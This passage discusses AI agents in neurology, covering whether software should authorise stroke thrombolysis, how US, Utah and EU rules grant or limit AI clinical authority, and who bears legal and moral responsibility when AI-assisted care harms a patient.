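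These arguments don't answer the strongest objection, which is that requiring a doctor to make the final decision could lead to more deaths. Suppose 30 of every 1,000 patients die when a doctor decides and 20 die when an agent does. The requirement would then lead to ten more deaths per 1,000 patients. Because it imposes this risk on patients, under the second premise its supporters would have to justify it to the families of those ten. Having a doctor available to explain the deaths would hardly be an adequate justification.

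### A stroke with no neurologist to call

Suppose that, in the night-time stroke case, the video link fails and the emergency physician can't reach a neurologist by phone. An AI system could analyse the scan, check the patient against the guideline's criteria and recommend thrombolysis. Its recommendation would replace the neurologist's advice, but the emergency physician could still make the decision. The lack of a neurologist is a good reason for better decision support, but it doesn't require an AI agent to decide.

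The harder case is an island clinic with a scanner and a nurse, where a storm has cut off access to any doctor. The choice is to let an agent authorise the drug or to leave the woman untreated, perhaps until the 4.5-hour window has closed. Matthias recognised that it makes no sense to require an expert's approval when no expert can be reached.

Let w be the share of treated patients for whom the drug was the wrong choice, G the average benefit to the others, and H the average harm to those treated wrongly. If the alternative is no thrombolysis, treatment by the agent does more good than harm when:

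(1 − w)·G > w·H, or w < G / (G + H)

If a wrong treatment did nine times as much harm as a right one did good, the agent would help on balance as long as fewer than one in ten treated patients received the drug wrongly. In a city hospital with a competent physician, the agent would have to beat the physician's results, which is a much higher standard, so an agent that is acceptable on the island might not be acceptable there.

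The island's health service could still arrange for people to answer for the decision. A stroke specialist could sign a standing order that sets the criteria for giving the drug, and the nurse could refuse to inject it if something looked wrong. *The legal dilemma of medical artificial intelligence in China* describes a similar role for doctors, who authorise an autonomous system beforehand and supervise it afterwards. It also calls for the patient's specific authorisation, which a woman with garbled speech may be unable to give, so the nurse would have to ask her husband. The agent would then have clinical authority over the injection, but the specialist and the health service would have to justify its decision.

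The trials described earlier tested software that supports doctors, and no study has measured how often an AI agent acting alone would cause a fatal haemorrhage. The health service should therefore not yet let an agent make the final decision outside a carefully supervised trial. A satellite phone would be a simpler solution because it would let a doctor hundreds of miles away decide.

Doctors seem unconvinced that staff shortages justify using AI that prescribes. When Zhang and colleagues asked where it should be used first, 24% of the doctors chose situations where relying on humans could cause a critical delay, but only 11% chose a shortage of qualified staff. The survey wasn't about stroke, and three quarters of the doctors worked in China's highest-level hospitals, where a shortage may be less familiar.

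### What would change with a perfectly accurate machine

An AI agent that always gave the correct probability of every outcome for every patient and treatment may never exist. But imagining one helps separate objections to today's technology from objections to any AI making the final decision.

| Claim | Today | With a perfectly accurate machine |
|---|---|---|
| A final decision imposes a risk on the patient | True of most clinical decisions | Still true, because the best treatment can end badly |
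| Whoever imposes the risk must justify it and bear the consequences | True as a moral claim | Still true |
| An agent can't justify its decisions | Mostly true, because its stated reasons are unreliable | Possibly false |
| An agent can't bear consequences | True | Still true, since accuracy would give it nothing to lose |
| Someone must judge what the patient values | True | Still true, though the patient should do this if she can |
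| An agent's errors may be unfamiliar and repeated | True, but how much it matters depends on how quickly people find them | False |

The first, second and fourth claims are enough to rule out the agent as the final decision-maker, even if it is perfectly accurate. Suppose it correctly tells the woman's husband that thrombolysis carries a 3% risk of a serious haemorrhage, he agrees, and she bleeds. The treatment was reasonable, but he may still ask why the hospital offered it and whether anyone considered what she would have wanted, and someone at the hospital has to be able to answer him.

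That person doesn't have to be a doctor who approved the injection. The case for having a doctor approve each decision rests mainly on the errors agents make today and the doctor's ability to catch them. It would weaken as agents improved, and for some tasks it could disappear. Better agents would not weaken the patient's claim to decide what happens to her own brain.

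## Where legal permission for an AI system to act comes from

Even if an island health service were willing to answer for an AI agent's decisions, it would still need to establish whether the agent could lawfully authorise thrombolysis. In the United States, clinical software can get permission to act in three ways. A regulator can clear a product for a stated use, a licensed clinician can delegate a task to it, or a government can license the AI service itself, much as it licenses a doctor. The first two are in everyday use. The third exists only in proposals, although a pilot in Utah comes close to it.

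| Source of permission | What it examines | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| Clearance of a product | Evidence that the product is safe and effective for one stated use | The device regulator |
| Delegation by a clinician | The clinician's training and conduct; she has to judge the software herself | The clinician or her hospital |
| Licence held by the AI service | The company's evidence that its service performs as well as a competent clinician | The authority that issued the licence |

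One system may need more than one kind of permission. The brain stimulators described earlier have regulatory approval as devices, but they also depend on delegation, because a clinician chooses the settings for each patient.

### Clearance for a stated use

The FDA regulates medical devices, including software, in the United States. For most devices of moderate risk, the manufacturer must show that its product is as safe and effective as a similar one already on the market. If there is no similar product, the FDA can create a new class with its own requirements. It did this for stroke software in February 2018, when it authorised Viz.ai's program for detecting suspected large-vessel occlusions. According to the agency's announcement, the company submitted a study of 300 CT scans that compared the program with two neuroradiologists.

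The new class covers triage and notification. If the software detects a possible occlusion, it alerts a specialist, who can look at the scan before the radiologist reports it. Under the federal regulation that defines the class, the software may not mark a spot on the original image or remove any scan from the reading queue. The ordinary reading remains the default for every patient. The software may therefore send an alert but not make a diagnosis. A hospital that took the absence of an alert as proof of an open artery would be using the software outside its cleared purpose.

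Some decision-support software needs no FDA clearance. The FDA updated its guidance on such software in January 2026. Hashem Zikry, an emergency physician, explains in the Los Angeles Times that a program falls outside device regulation if a doctor can independently review the basis for its recommendation. His example is software that warns a doctor about a dangerous drug interaction before she signs a prescription. An epilepsy clinic could use such a program without clearance if the program showed which drugs interact and the source of the warning.

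This exemption covers less of neurology than of many other fields. The federal statute behind it does not exempt software that analyses medical images or signals, so a program that reads CT scans or EEGs is a device, however clearly it explains its output. Zikry adds that there is no comparable exemption for time-critical recommendations or for AI that deals with patients directly. A program that recommended thrombolysis from the written record alone would therefore probably still need clearance. This is sensible, because a physician with only minutes to act has little chance to check the basis for the advice.

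UpDoc, the software that instructs patients on their insulin, needs two kinds of permission. The FDA's clearance covers the product, and the limits a clinician sets for each patient work as a standing order. If a patient develops kidney disease, her clinician can end that order the same day without waiting for the FDA. The clearance wouldn't cover the same method applied to an epilepsy drug, so the company would need new evidence for that use.

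There seems to be no cleared chatbot for neurology. In July 2026, an FDA spokesperson told the Associated Press, in a report carried by KSL, that the agency had not authorised any AI chatbots. The agency apparently doesn't count UpDoc as one. The statement does not rule out that a cleared product uses generative AI for a narrower purpose, such as drafting part of an imaging report. Among the neurological tools described earlier, the cleared EEG products are classifiers, and the language-model agents that interpret nerve and muscle tests are not cleared.

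### Delegation by a licensed clinician

A state licensing board examines a doctor's training and can suspend her licence if she practises badly. When she delegates a task to software, she does so under that licence, and the board may never review the software. *The AI Doctor Will See You Now*, a 2026 overview by the law firm Holland & Knight, finds that states are willing to let AI support care, and sometimes deliver it, but expect licensed humans to remain accountable.

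Some states limit what a doctor can delegate to AI. JD Supra's *New Year, New AI Rules* describes a Texas law, in force since September 2025, that lets practitioners use AI for diagnosis or treatment only if they personally review everything it generates before making a clinical decision. A neurologist in Texas can have software draft an EEG report, but she must read the draft before starting treatment based on it.

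*Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (Tyroch, 2026) reprints a stricter policy from the AMA. The policy calls for a "qualified human" to be able to intervene in decisions that AI influences. It defines this person as a licensed physician who could provide the same service without AI. For an EEG report, that means a physician trained to read EEGs. An emergency physician at a small hospital would not qualify, so the hospital with the most to gain from the software would first have to find a specialist to supervise it, perhaps remotely. The policy allows a few exceptions and is not law, but it shows how a rule meant to protect patients can keep software away from the places that most lack specialists.

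### Utah's waiver for prescription renewals

Utah has tested letting software act without clearance or a clinician's decision in each case. A 2024 law lets the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy waive specific rules for companies that want to test AI. In October 2025, the office, the state's professional licensing division and the telehealth company Doctronic signed a 12-month contract, published as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement*. The contract allowed Doctronic's AI to authorise renewals of existing prescriptions for Utah residents. The service launched publicly in January 2026.

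The licensing division agreed not to treat these renewals as unlicensed practice. It also agreed not to pursue a doctor merely for being the named prescriber if she had no direct contact with the patient. A renewal could therefore carry the name of a doctor who had not decided to issue it. The waiver did not change federal law or the legal rights of injured patients. Either the office or Doctronic could end the agreement at any time and for any reason.

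To renew a prescription, a patient proves her identity and photographs the label on her medicine. The system checks a national pharmacy database for a more recent prescription. It then asks why she takes the drug, whether it works and whether it causes side effects. It also asks about other medicines, allergies and recent illness. If it finds no problem, it can renew the drug for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it sends the case to a doctor. It is not allowed to start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports a price of $4 per renewal.

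Doctronic planned to reduce human review in three phases. Doctors would check every renewal for the first 250 patients before it went to a pharmacy, and every renewal for the next 1,000 patients after it went to the pharmacy. After that, they would check 5% to 10% of renewals each month. Becker's Hospital Review describes the first phase as 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, which would be a much stricter test than 250 patients in total.

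The agreement listed 192 drugs, so 250 patients renewing one drug each would provide an average of 1.3 renewals per drug. Even if doctors found no dangerous renewals among the 250 renewals, the true rate of dangerous renewals could plausibly be as high as 1.2%, because statisticians estimate the upper limit as roughly 3/n when nothing goes wrong in n cases. The state later made the test less mechanical by requiring consistent safety in the first phase before the second could begin.

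### The neurological drugs on the list

The list includes migraine drugs and several others that matter to neurologists, but it omits all the standard antiseizure drugs and levodopa, the main drug for Parkinson's disease. The last column below gives examples of known risks that a renewal could overlook, not of harm in the pilot.

| Purpose | Drugs on the original list | What a renewal could overlook |
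|---|---|---|
| Migraine | Rizatriptan, rimegepant, propranolol and a painkiller containing butalbital | Headaches caused by taking rizatriptan or the painkiller too often |
| Parkinson's disease | Pramipexole, ropinirole | Compulsive gambling or spending that the patient hides |
| Alzheimer's disease | Donepezil, memantine | Fainting from a slow heartbeat, which donepezil can cause |
| Preventing strokes | Apixaban, rivaroxaban, clopidogrel | New bleeding or, for the first two, failing kidneys |

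The system would detect most of these problems only if the patient reported them accurately. A man with Alzheimer's disease may have forgotten that he fainted last week, and his wife can't correct him if he answers the questions alone. A neurologist who knew the couple would ask her. For such patients, the system would need a reliable way to involve a carer or escalate the case.

### Objections from doctors and lawyers

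The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the agreement only after the system was live, and in a letter dated 20 April 2026 it recommended suspending the pilot immediately. It argued that every renewal is a clinical decision, because the doctor has to check for side effects and new interactions and consider whether the drug still works. Patients who keep renewing a drug without such a check may spend years on outdated treatment.

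The state refused the next day. In its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce acknowledged that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter, but described the board's role as advisory. It said practising specialists had reviewed the pilot before launch and a physician was still approving every renewal. That answers the board's concern about the first phase but not about later phases, when renewals would reach the pharmacy before a doctor had seen them.

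Two weeks later, the AI office accepted part of the medical argument. Its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) acknowledged that pharmacy records show which drugs a patient has collected but not recent blood tests or new diagnoses, and that the missing information matters most in chronic disease, which the pilot was designed to treat. The office still decided not to require access to full medical records, partly because many ordinary renewals happen without them. Utah pharmacists, for example, can already give a 30-day emergency refill without the prescriber's authorisation.

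The office did propose tightening the limits by removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and having the AI ask about bleeding and symptoms of brain haemorrhage before each renewal of the three stroke-prevention drugs. If a patient reported any of these, the case would go to a doctor. KSL reported that by July the state had removed several drugs, including one for irregular heartbeats. A third-party security test found potential weaknesses under deliberate misuse, but the office considers harm to typical users unlikely, according to its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page.

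The legal scholars Sara Gerke and I. Glenn Cohen and the physician Ravi Parikh raised a different objection in the New England Journal of Medicine. Technology Networks' *Autonomous AI Prescription Renewals Raise Clinical and Legal Concerns* explains that Utah can waive its own laws but not federal ones. If the software is a medical device, it would normally need FDA authorisation, which it doesn't appear to have. Federal drug law also requires a "practitioner licensed by law" to authorise refills, which Gerke takes to mean a human. If she is right, a renewal that no doctor authorised would break federal law even though Utah allowed it.

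Doctronic's executives regard the system as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. They would not tell the Associated Press whether they had sought the FDA's permission. Becker's Hospital Review reported that the FDA declined to comment to Politico in January, saying the matter fell outside its purview. Gerke thinks the pilot's future depends on the agency, which could still decide that the software is a device. Until the FDA or a court decides, a doctor or pharmacist can't be sure that the state's permission is enough.

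### What the first results show

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The AI escalated the remaining 28% of cases, and physicians considered 31% of these escalations overcautious.

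Out of 1,000 requests, the system would recommend 720 renewals, including about 65 for which the physician would want more information. If the system behaved the same way in the third phase and physicians checked 5% to 10% of renewals, they would see only three to seven of those 65. The others would go ahead without the extra information. Many of these renewals would probably do no harm, but the agreement rate doesn't show how many.

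The physicians worked for Doctronic and judged each case on the information its AI had collected. If the AI missed a recent fall, the reviewer might have missed it too, and the two could have agreed on an unsafe renewal. The American College of Physicians argued in a letter to the board's chair that agreement rates alone don't establish that the system is safe for independent use. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes that the sample was small and that the state has started an independent review. It also describes the pilot as still in its first phase, so a doctor had to approve every renewal in these results.

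In *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), Stanford health law scholar Michelle Mello warned of scope creep. According to TechTarget, she is concerned that once a system is in place, its maker may be able to change it significantly with less scrutiny than it first received. A neurologist might accept automatic renewal of rizatriptan and later find that the same service was also renewing antiseizure drugs.

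### From one pilot to a state law

Utah has since expanded the experiment. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes three agreements announced on 5 October, covering acne treatment, pelvic-floor physiotherapy and another prescription-renewal service, August AI. FOX 13 News' *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* reports that August AI's list has about 148 drugs, starting with lower-risk ones. The state added clearer liability terms, better links to medical records and third-party evaluation, which address several criticisms of the first pilot. Doctronic's 12-month term ended later in October, although its agreement allowed one extension of up to a year.

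On 24 November, the AI office posted a draft law for the 2027 legislative session. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) explains that it would divide clinical AI into three classes:

- An assistive system takes no clinical action until a licensed provider decides.
- A directive system follows a written protocol that has been approved, and a provider looks at the case only after the system has acted.
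- An integrated autonomous system can make a diagnosis, start treatment or prescribe a drug with no meaningful review at all.

A review counts as meaningful only if a licensed provider assesses the system's output for that particular patient before the patient receives it. Checking one in ten renewals the following month would not count. Under these definitions, Doctronic's first phase looks assistive if the review is meaningful, the second phase looks directive, and the third looks autonomous. The directive class would give a standing order for AI a clear place in state law. The office describes the draft as "not set in stone", and legislators could change it considerably.

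### A licence for the AI service

The Cicero Institute, a US policy group founded by the technology investor Joe Lonsdale, wants states to go further and license AI services permanently. In *Unleashing Clinical AI* (2026), it proposes licensing AI as a "clinical practice" instead of regulating it as a product, so that companies wouldn't have to wait years for federal clearance. Version 2.1 of its model bill, published in September 2026, would let a licensed company offer AI that diagnoses, treats or prescribes without a human supervising each case. Earlier versions failed to pass in Idaho and Iowa.

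Supporters have a serious argument about access. The Utah memorandum cites an estimate that 22.1% of the state's adults have no primary care provider, and research linking about 125,000 US deaths a year to patients not taking their medicines as prescribed. Zikry, who works for a company that uses AI to provide care, argues that for most Americans the alternative to AI is no care, rather than a trusted family doctor. Someone with atrial fibrillation who runs out of apixaban over a holiday weekend has a higher risk of stroke, and a renewal within minutes could prevent one.

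The size of the benefit is still unknown. Gerke and her co-authors point out that people also miss medicines because of cost, side effects or complicated instructions, which faster renewals can't fix. The drugs that are most dangerous to run out of are often also dangerous to renew by mistake. For apixaban, a short emergency supply followed by a doctor's review might provide most of the benefit with less risk.

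The institute's summary, *The AI Clinical Services Act*, sets out when a company would need a licence. Software that suggested a change of treatment for a chronic condition such as epilepsy would be exempt. A company would need a licence for software that advised on a critical, urgent decision such as thrombolysis, and the highest level of licence for an agent that authorised the treatment by itself. The company would also have to carry malpractice insurance, report its performance every year and keep its system to the use for which it had been validated.

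Despite these safeguards, the bill would make permission easier to obtain than to restrict. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026), a new company would receive a provisional licence for two years, then a full one if it performed at least as well as a reasonably prudent human provider. If the state didn't decide within 90 days, the company would automatically receive the provisional licence on its sworn statement. Any rule that materially restricted what AI providers may do would need a two-thirds vote of an advisory board appointed by the governor, and no other licensing board could restrict reliance on them. A medical board like Utah's would have even less influence than it had over the pilot.

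Cicero's director for health policy, Adam Meier, told the Associated Press that opposition comes mainly from doctors' fears for their income and jobs. Doctors do have an economic interest, but that doesn't answer the Utah board's point that a patient's health can change between renewals. The 90-day deadline and the two-thirds rule would also serve the economic interests of AI companies.

A federal bill, H.R. 238, would remove one of Gerke's legal objections. According to ABC News' *Bill Would Allow AI to Prescribe Drugs* (2025), it would let AI count as a practitioner eligible to prescribe if the state authorised it and the FDA approved it. A company would need both permissions, whereas Doctronic has relied on Utah's alone. The bill doesn't specify which drugs AI could prescribe or whether a physician would have to review the prescriptions. It went to a House committee in January 2025, and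 a similar bill from 2023 never got out of committee.

### What the AMA would license

In March 2026, Roxanne Tyroch, a physician, proposed that the American Medical Association (AMA) draft model laws against substituting AI for a physician in prescribing and against independent licences for AI "providers". That summer, the association's delegates adopted a policy on AI in diagnosis, prescribing and care management. Pierce reports in *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert* that such tools must be part of a physician-led team and work at the treating physician's direction. The association's *AMA policies to ensure AI supports—not replaces—physician judgment* states that AI is to be an assistive tool, not an autonomous decision-maker.

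The governance framework that the AMA released in October, which an earlier section applied to a seizure alarm, leaves more room for AI to act. It allows for the possibility of licensing an AI system, but a footnote quoted in Nonalgorithmic defines this as authorisation "to operate in a defined clinical capacity, not licensure to practice medicine". Such a licence might let the alarm page a doctor but not diagnose epilepsy, even if the company believed it was able to.

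Like the AMA's approach, Cicero's bill ties each system to a validated use. They differ more in who holds the licence and who can limit it. Cicero would license a company as a provider and make new restrictions difficult, whereas the AMA would authorise one function at a time and make continued authority depend on performance. The AMA's approach is safer for neurology, because good evidence that a system can do one task, such as detecting a blocked artery, is little evidence that it can do another, such as forecasting recovery from a coma.

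The AMA still has to reconcile its framework with its summer policy. An AI that renewed migraine drugs with excellent results might qualify for authority under the framework. But if the patient's own neurologist had no part in the arrangement, the AI would not be working at the treating physician's direction, as the summer policy calls for.

### Human oversight in the European Union

In the European Union, medical software needs a CE mark under device law, and the AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include most AI that needs an independent assessment as a medical device. Article 14 of the Act requires the provider, usually the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and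 stop the system.

A hospital that uses the system has its own duties under Article 26. It must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If nobody at the hospital can read an EEG, having a manager sign the software's reports would not meet the oversight duty. The hospital must suspend use of the system and inform the provider if it has reason to think the system endangers patients.

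Article 14 requires human oversight that suits the system's risks, autonomy and setting, but a person does not have to approve every output. An adaptive brain stimulator could plausibly meet the requirement with fixed limits, a record for the neurologist to review and a way to return to constant stimulation. It will be harder to ensure that awareness of automation bias prevents mistakes, since the physicians in the Pakistani trial followed planted errors even after taking a course on evaluating AI.

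These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the AI Act itself, which include emergency patient triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices. Device law will protect a hospital that buys EEG software in 2027, but if the hospital wants to be able to reverse the software's reports or switch it off, it should put that in the contract.

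## Who answers when a patient is harmed

Permission to use an AI system doesn't settle who answers for an injury it helps to cause. Suppose that at 1 a.m. a 58-year-old bus driver loses the use of his right arm and can't find his words. His wife takes him to a small hospital, where software checks his CT angiogram for a large-vessel occlusion and reports none. The on-call emergency doctor gives him thrombolysis. She has five other patients, so she accepts the software's result without opening the scan. Because of that result, she doesn't arrange a transfer for thrombectomy. At 7 a.m. a radiologist reads the scan and sees a blocked artery. By then much of the brain tissue it supplied has died, and the driver never works again or regains fluent speech.

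The hospital had replaced its CT scanner two months earlier. The developer had warned by email that its software missed more occlusions on the new scanner model, but the manager who received the email didn't pass it on to the emergency department.

### Four kinds of responsibility

Everything that helped cause the harm is causally responsible for it, but causal responsibility does not by itself show that anyone deserves blame. The software's mistake, the doctor's decision, the forgotten email and the clot itself all contributed to the driver's disability.

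Moral responsibility, meaning whom people can fairly blame, depends on what each person knew and could have done. The doctor didn't know about the new scanner's problem, but she could have opened the scan. The manager never met the driver, but he had the one piece of information that would have made the doctor distrust the result. Philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for cases where nobody had enough knowledge and control to deserve blame, but here several people had some of each.

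A doctor is also professionally accountable, meaning she must explain herself to the bodies that oversee her profession. A licensing board could question this doctor, order more training or suspend her, even if the driver had recovered. It has no such power over the developer's engineers, because they don't hold medical licences.

Legal liability is the obligation to compensate the driver. It can exist without moral fault, as when a careful hospital has to pay for an employee's mistake. Someone can also be plainly at fault without being liable. If the artery had reopened by itself at 2 a.m. and the driver had gone home well, the doctor would have been just as careless but would have owed him nothing.

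### The doctor's duty and the standard of care

To win a malpractice claim in the United States, the driver would have to show that the doctor owed him a duty of care, that her care fell below the standard, and that this caused his injury. Practical Neurology describes the duty as non-delegable, so a doctor can't get rid of it by handing the work to someone or something else. She can't defend herself just by pointing out that the software found no clot. But the duty doesn't make her liable for every bad result, because the driver still has to prove that her care was poor.

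The article adds that liability does not transfer to the company that sells a language model when the model's advice is wrong. This is true of the doctor's own liability, but the company may be separately liable to the patient, who can sue both.

The standard of care is what a reasonable and prudent doctor in the same field would have done in similar circumstances. The driver's experts would argue that sudden weakness with loss of speech pointed to a blocked large artery, and that a careful emergency doctor would have opened the scan or called a stroke centre. The doctor's experts might reply that colleagues in small hospitals routinely rely on the software at that hour. That argument would be weak if the FDA had cleared the software only to send alerts, as it did with Viz.ai's, because the lack of an alert would not have been meant to rule out a blockage.

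According to Practical Neurology, a neurologist's main legal protection is a written record of AI use and independent reasoning. Such a record helps only if it is true. If the doctor had written "AI result reviewed and verified", the hospital's image viewer would probably have shown that she never opened the scan.

The driver could prove carelessness and still lose on causation. Courts ordinarily ask whether proper care would more likely than not have prevented the injury. Suppose that 46 of every 100 patients like him live independently after thrombectomy and 27 do without it, which is roughly what the main trials found. If the procedure makes nobody dependent who would otherwise have been independent, it would spare 19 of the 73 patients who are disabled without it:

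(46 − 27) / (100 − 27) = 19/73 = 26%

That is a large benefit for a treatment, but it falls well short of 50%. The driver's own scan could improve his case, for instance if it showed that most of the threatened tissue was still alive at 2 a.m. Some US states also compensate patients for losing a chance of a better outcome, which English courts have generally refused to do in medical cases.

### The hospital's two kinds of liability

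A hospital normally has to pay for its employees' negligence, even if it did nothing wrong itself. Many US emergency doctors are independent contractors, and a patient harmed by one might have to show that the hospital had presented the doctor as its own to hold the hospital liable. In Britain's NHS, the hospital usually pays compensation for a hospital doctor's negligence, not the doctor.

The hospital also has its own duties, such as choosing suitable equipment, testing it and telling staff about known faults. The driver's claim is probably strongest on these duties, because the hospital changed the scanner without retesting the software and its manager ignored a written warning. The jury could accept this part of the claim whatever it thought of the doctor.

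For some software, the hospital is the only safeguard. Cognizant's *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026) gives the example of the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used program that warns of a life-threatening reaction to infection. In an external test it missed 67% of the patients who had the condition. The FDA had not cleared it, so hospitals had to check for themselves how well it worked, which they often don't do. Medical Brief quotes Derek Angus, who co-wrote a JAMA report on AI in healthcare, as saying that "the tools that are most adopted have been least evaluated", so a hospital would be unwise to treat a product's popularity as evidence of its quality.

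A new California law makes hospitals' responsibility more explicit by requiring health facilities to ensure that clinicians keep their independent judgement when they use clinical AI (KFF, *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care*, 2026). In *What To Expect From Calif.'s Incoming Health AI Laws* (2026), the lawyers Pitts and Hennessy conclude that hospitals and clinics, as well as developers, will have to answer for AI used at the bedside. Under such a law, a hospital would struggle to defend a policy of transferring patients only if the software had found an occlusion.

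### Suing the developer

Under product liability law, companies must pay for injuries caused by defective products. In the United States, a product can be defective because of its design, a fault in its manufacture or an inadequate warning. A missed occlusion doesn't prove a defect, since every detector misses some. The driver would do better to argue that a safer design was possible, such as software that recognised images from a scanner it hadn't been tested on and withheld a result.

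The developer would reply that it had warned the hospital. US courts often accept that the maker of a medical product can warn the professionals who use it instead of the patient. The lawyers would then argue about whether an email to a manager was enough. They might also have to argue about whether software counts as a product, which courts have disagreed about.

Contracts can protect the developer too. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, describes a wrongful-death case in Alabama involving a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. Most developers of decision support could include the same clause, even if they know that doctors seldom overrule their product.

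Another common term is an indemnification clause, in which one party promises to cover the other's losses. If the hospital had signed one in the developer's favour and the driver won his case against the developer, the hospital would have to pay.

Makers of implanted brain stimulators have a different advantage, because the US Supreme Court ruled in 2008 that federal law blocks many state-law claims over devices that have passed the FDA's most demanding review. Their devices go through that review, while stroke software usually takes an easier route. A patient harmed by a stimulator's approved design might therefore have a weaker claim than the driver, even though the stimulator acts on the brain by itself.

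### Liable for following it or for ignoring it

The driver's doctor is in trouble because she followed the software. If it had correctly reported an occlusion and she had dismissed the alert, his lawyers would have asked why she ignored a tool the hospital had bought for this purpose.

Practical Neurology finds the same problem in the choice to use AI at all. If most neurologists come to use it for checking drug interactions, a neurologist who doesn't could fall below the standard of care. A neurologist could also breach the standard by using AI in a way that a reasonable colleague wouldn't. While habits are changing this quickly, neurologists can't be sure what a court will expect three years later.

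According to Arab 48's *بريطانيا* (2026), Britain's Medical Protection Society, which represents doctors accused of malpractice, raised a similar concern, warning that doctors could bear full liability for a mistake that began with the AI. One of its examples is software that wrongly recommends more warfarin, a blood thinner that many people take to prevent strokes. A doctor who follows that advice could cause a severe haemorrhage, but if she rejects a correct recommendation, the patient could have a stroke that the higher dose would have prevented.

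Lawsuits also give doctors a distorted picture of their own judgement. When a doctor rightly overrules the software, the patient does well and nobody sues, so her decisions to overrule it reach court only when they turn out badly.

### What mock jurors decided

Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested how AI affects blame in a randomised experiment published in NEJM AI in 2025. More than 1,300 people read about two lawsuits against a radiologist (Medicine@Brown, 2025). In one, the radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. In the other, he had missed an abnormality on a chest scan, and the delay in treatment led to the patient's death. The participants decided, as jurors would, whether the radiologist had failed in his duty.

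The researchers varied what participants learned about the AI. The figures below are the shares of participants who sided with the patient, as reported in 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (2025).

| What participants learned | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist didn't use AI | 56.3% | 63.5% |
| The AI also missed the abnormality | 50.0% | 65.2% |
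| The AI found the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI also missed it, and they knew how often its negative results were wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |

An AI that made the same mistake did not clearly protect the radiologist, since the differences between the first two rows could easily be due to chance. He fared much worse when the AI had been right. In the bleeding case, the share of people who blamed him was 23 percentage points higher when the AI had found the abnormality than when it had missed it too.

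The last row gives the false omission rate, the share of the AI's negative results that are wrong. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that participants viewed the radiologist more favourably when they were told about error rates. This is reasonable, because agreeing with a usually reliable tool looks less careless. But a false omission rate can mislead a jury, because it depends on how many patients have the condition.

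The stroke software in the plain-CT study described earlier found about 88% of occlusions. Among 1,000 patients of whom 50 have an occlusion, it would miss 6 and correctly clear 866, so 6 of its 872 negative results would be wrong, a false omission rate of 0.7%. The rate was higher in the study itself, at 13/346 or 3.8%, because almost a quarter of the patients had an occlusion. The software was equally good at finding occlusions in both cases. A lawyer could truthfully tell the jury that more than 99% of its negative results in the group of 1,000 were right, although it missed about 12% of occlusions. Neither figure would apply to the driver's hospital, because of its new scanner.

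A second experiment, reported in *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, examined what the radiologist did with the AI's result. The 282 participants read about a 50-year-old who came to an emergency department with sudden neurological symptoms. The AI flagged possible bleeding on the brain scan, but the radiologist wrongly disagreed. The patient then received thrombolysis, which worsened the haemorrhage and caused irreversible injury, according to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026).

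*How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (Penn State Health News, 2026) describes an experiment in which participants judged a radiologist whose patient was injured. Nearly 75% of those told that he had read the scan once, after the AI flagged it, thought he had failed in his duty, compared with 53% of those told that he had read it both before and after. The injury was the same in both versions. Reading twice made the radiologist look more careful, but the experiment can't show whether it would prevent injuries, and a second reading would take time that a stroke patient may not have.

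One of the researchers told Penn State Health News that radiologists have an incentive to agree with AI because "the cost of disagreeing with it is too high". If so, fear of a lawsuit could worsen automation bias. A radiologist who thinks a shadow flagged by the AI is harmless might still report possible bleeding, and the patient might then go without a drug that would have helped.

Both experiments used short written summaries. Jurors in a trial hear witnesses, see the patient and argue with one another, so the percentages probably predict real verdicts poorly. The comparisons between groups are more useful, because random assignment makes it likely that the information about the AI caused the differences.

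### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described a related danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that when an automated system fails, the nearest human can absorb the blame despite having had little control over it, and that this protects the technology and the company behind it.

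One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots made serious mistakes, but automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand in such conditions and then returned control to them in an emergency.

The driver's doctor is in a somewhat similar position. She didn't choose the software, install the scanner or decide that no radiologist would work at night. But her name is on the notes, so an investigation could easily look only at her. The hospital might send her on a course about AI and leave the software running on the same scanner.

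The idea can also excuse too much. The doctor could have opened the scan, and a call to a stroke centre might have saved the driver's speech. Although she had little control over the software, she had a good deal of control over how she used its result. Fair investigators would ask whether she had the time, training and information to do better that night, and would ask the manager the same questions about the scanner.

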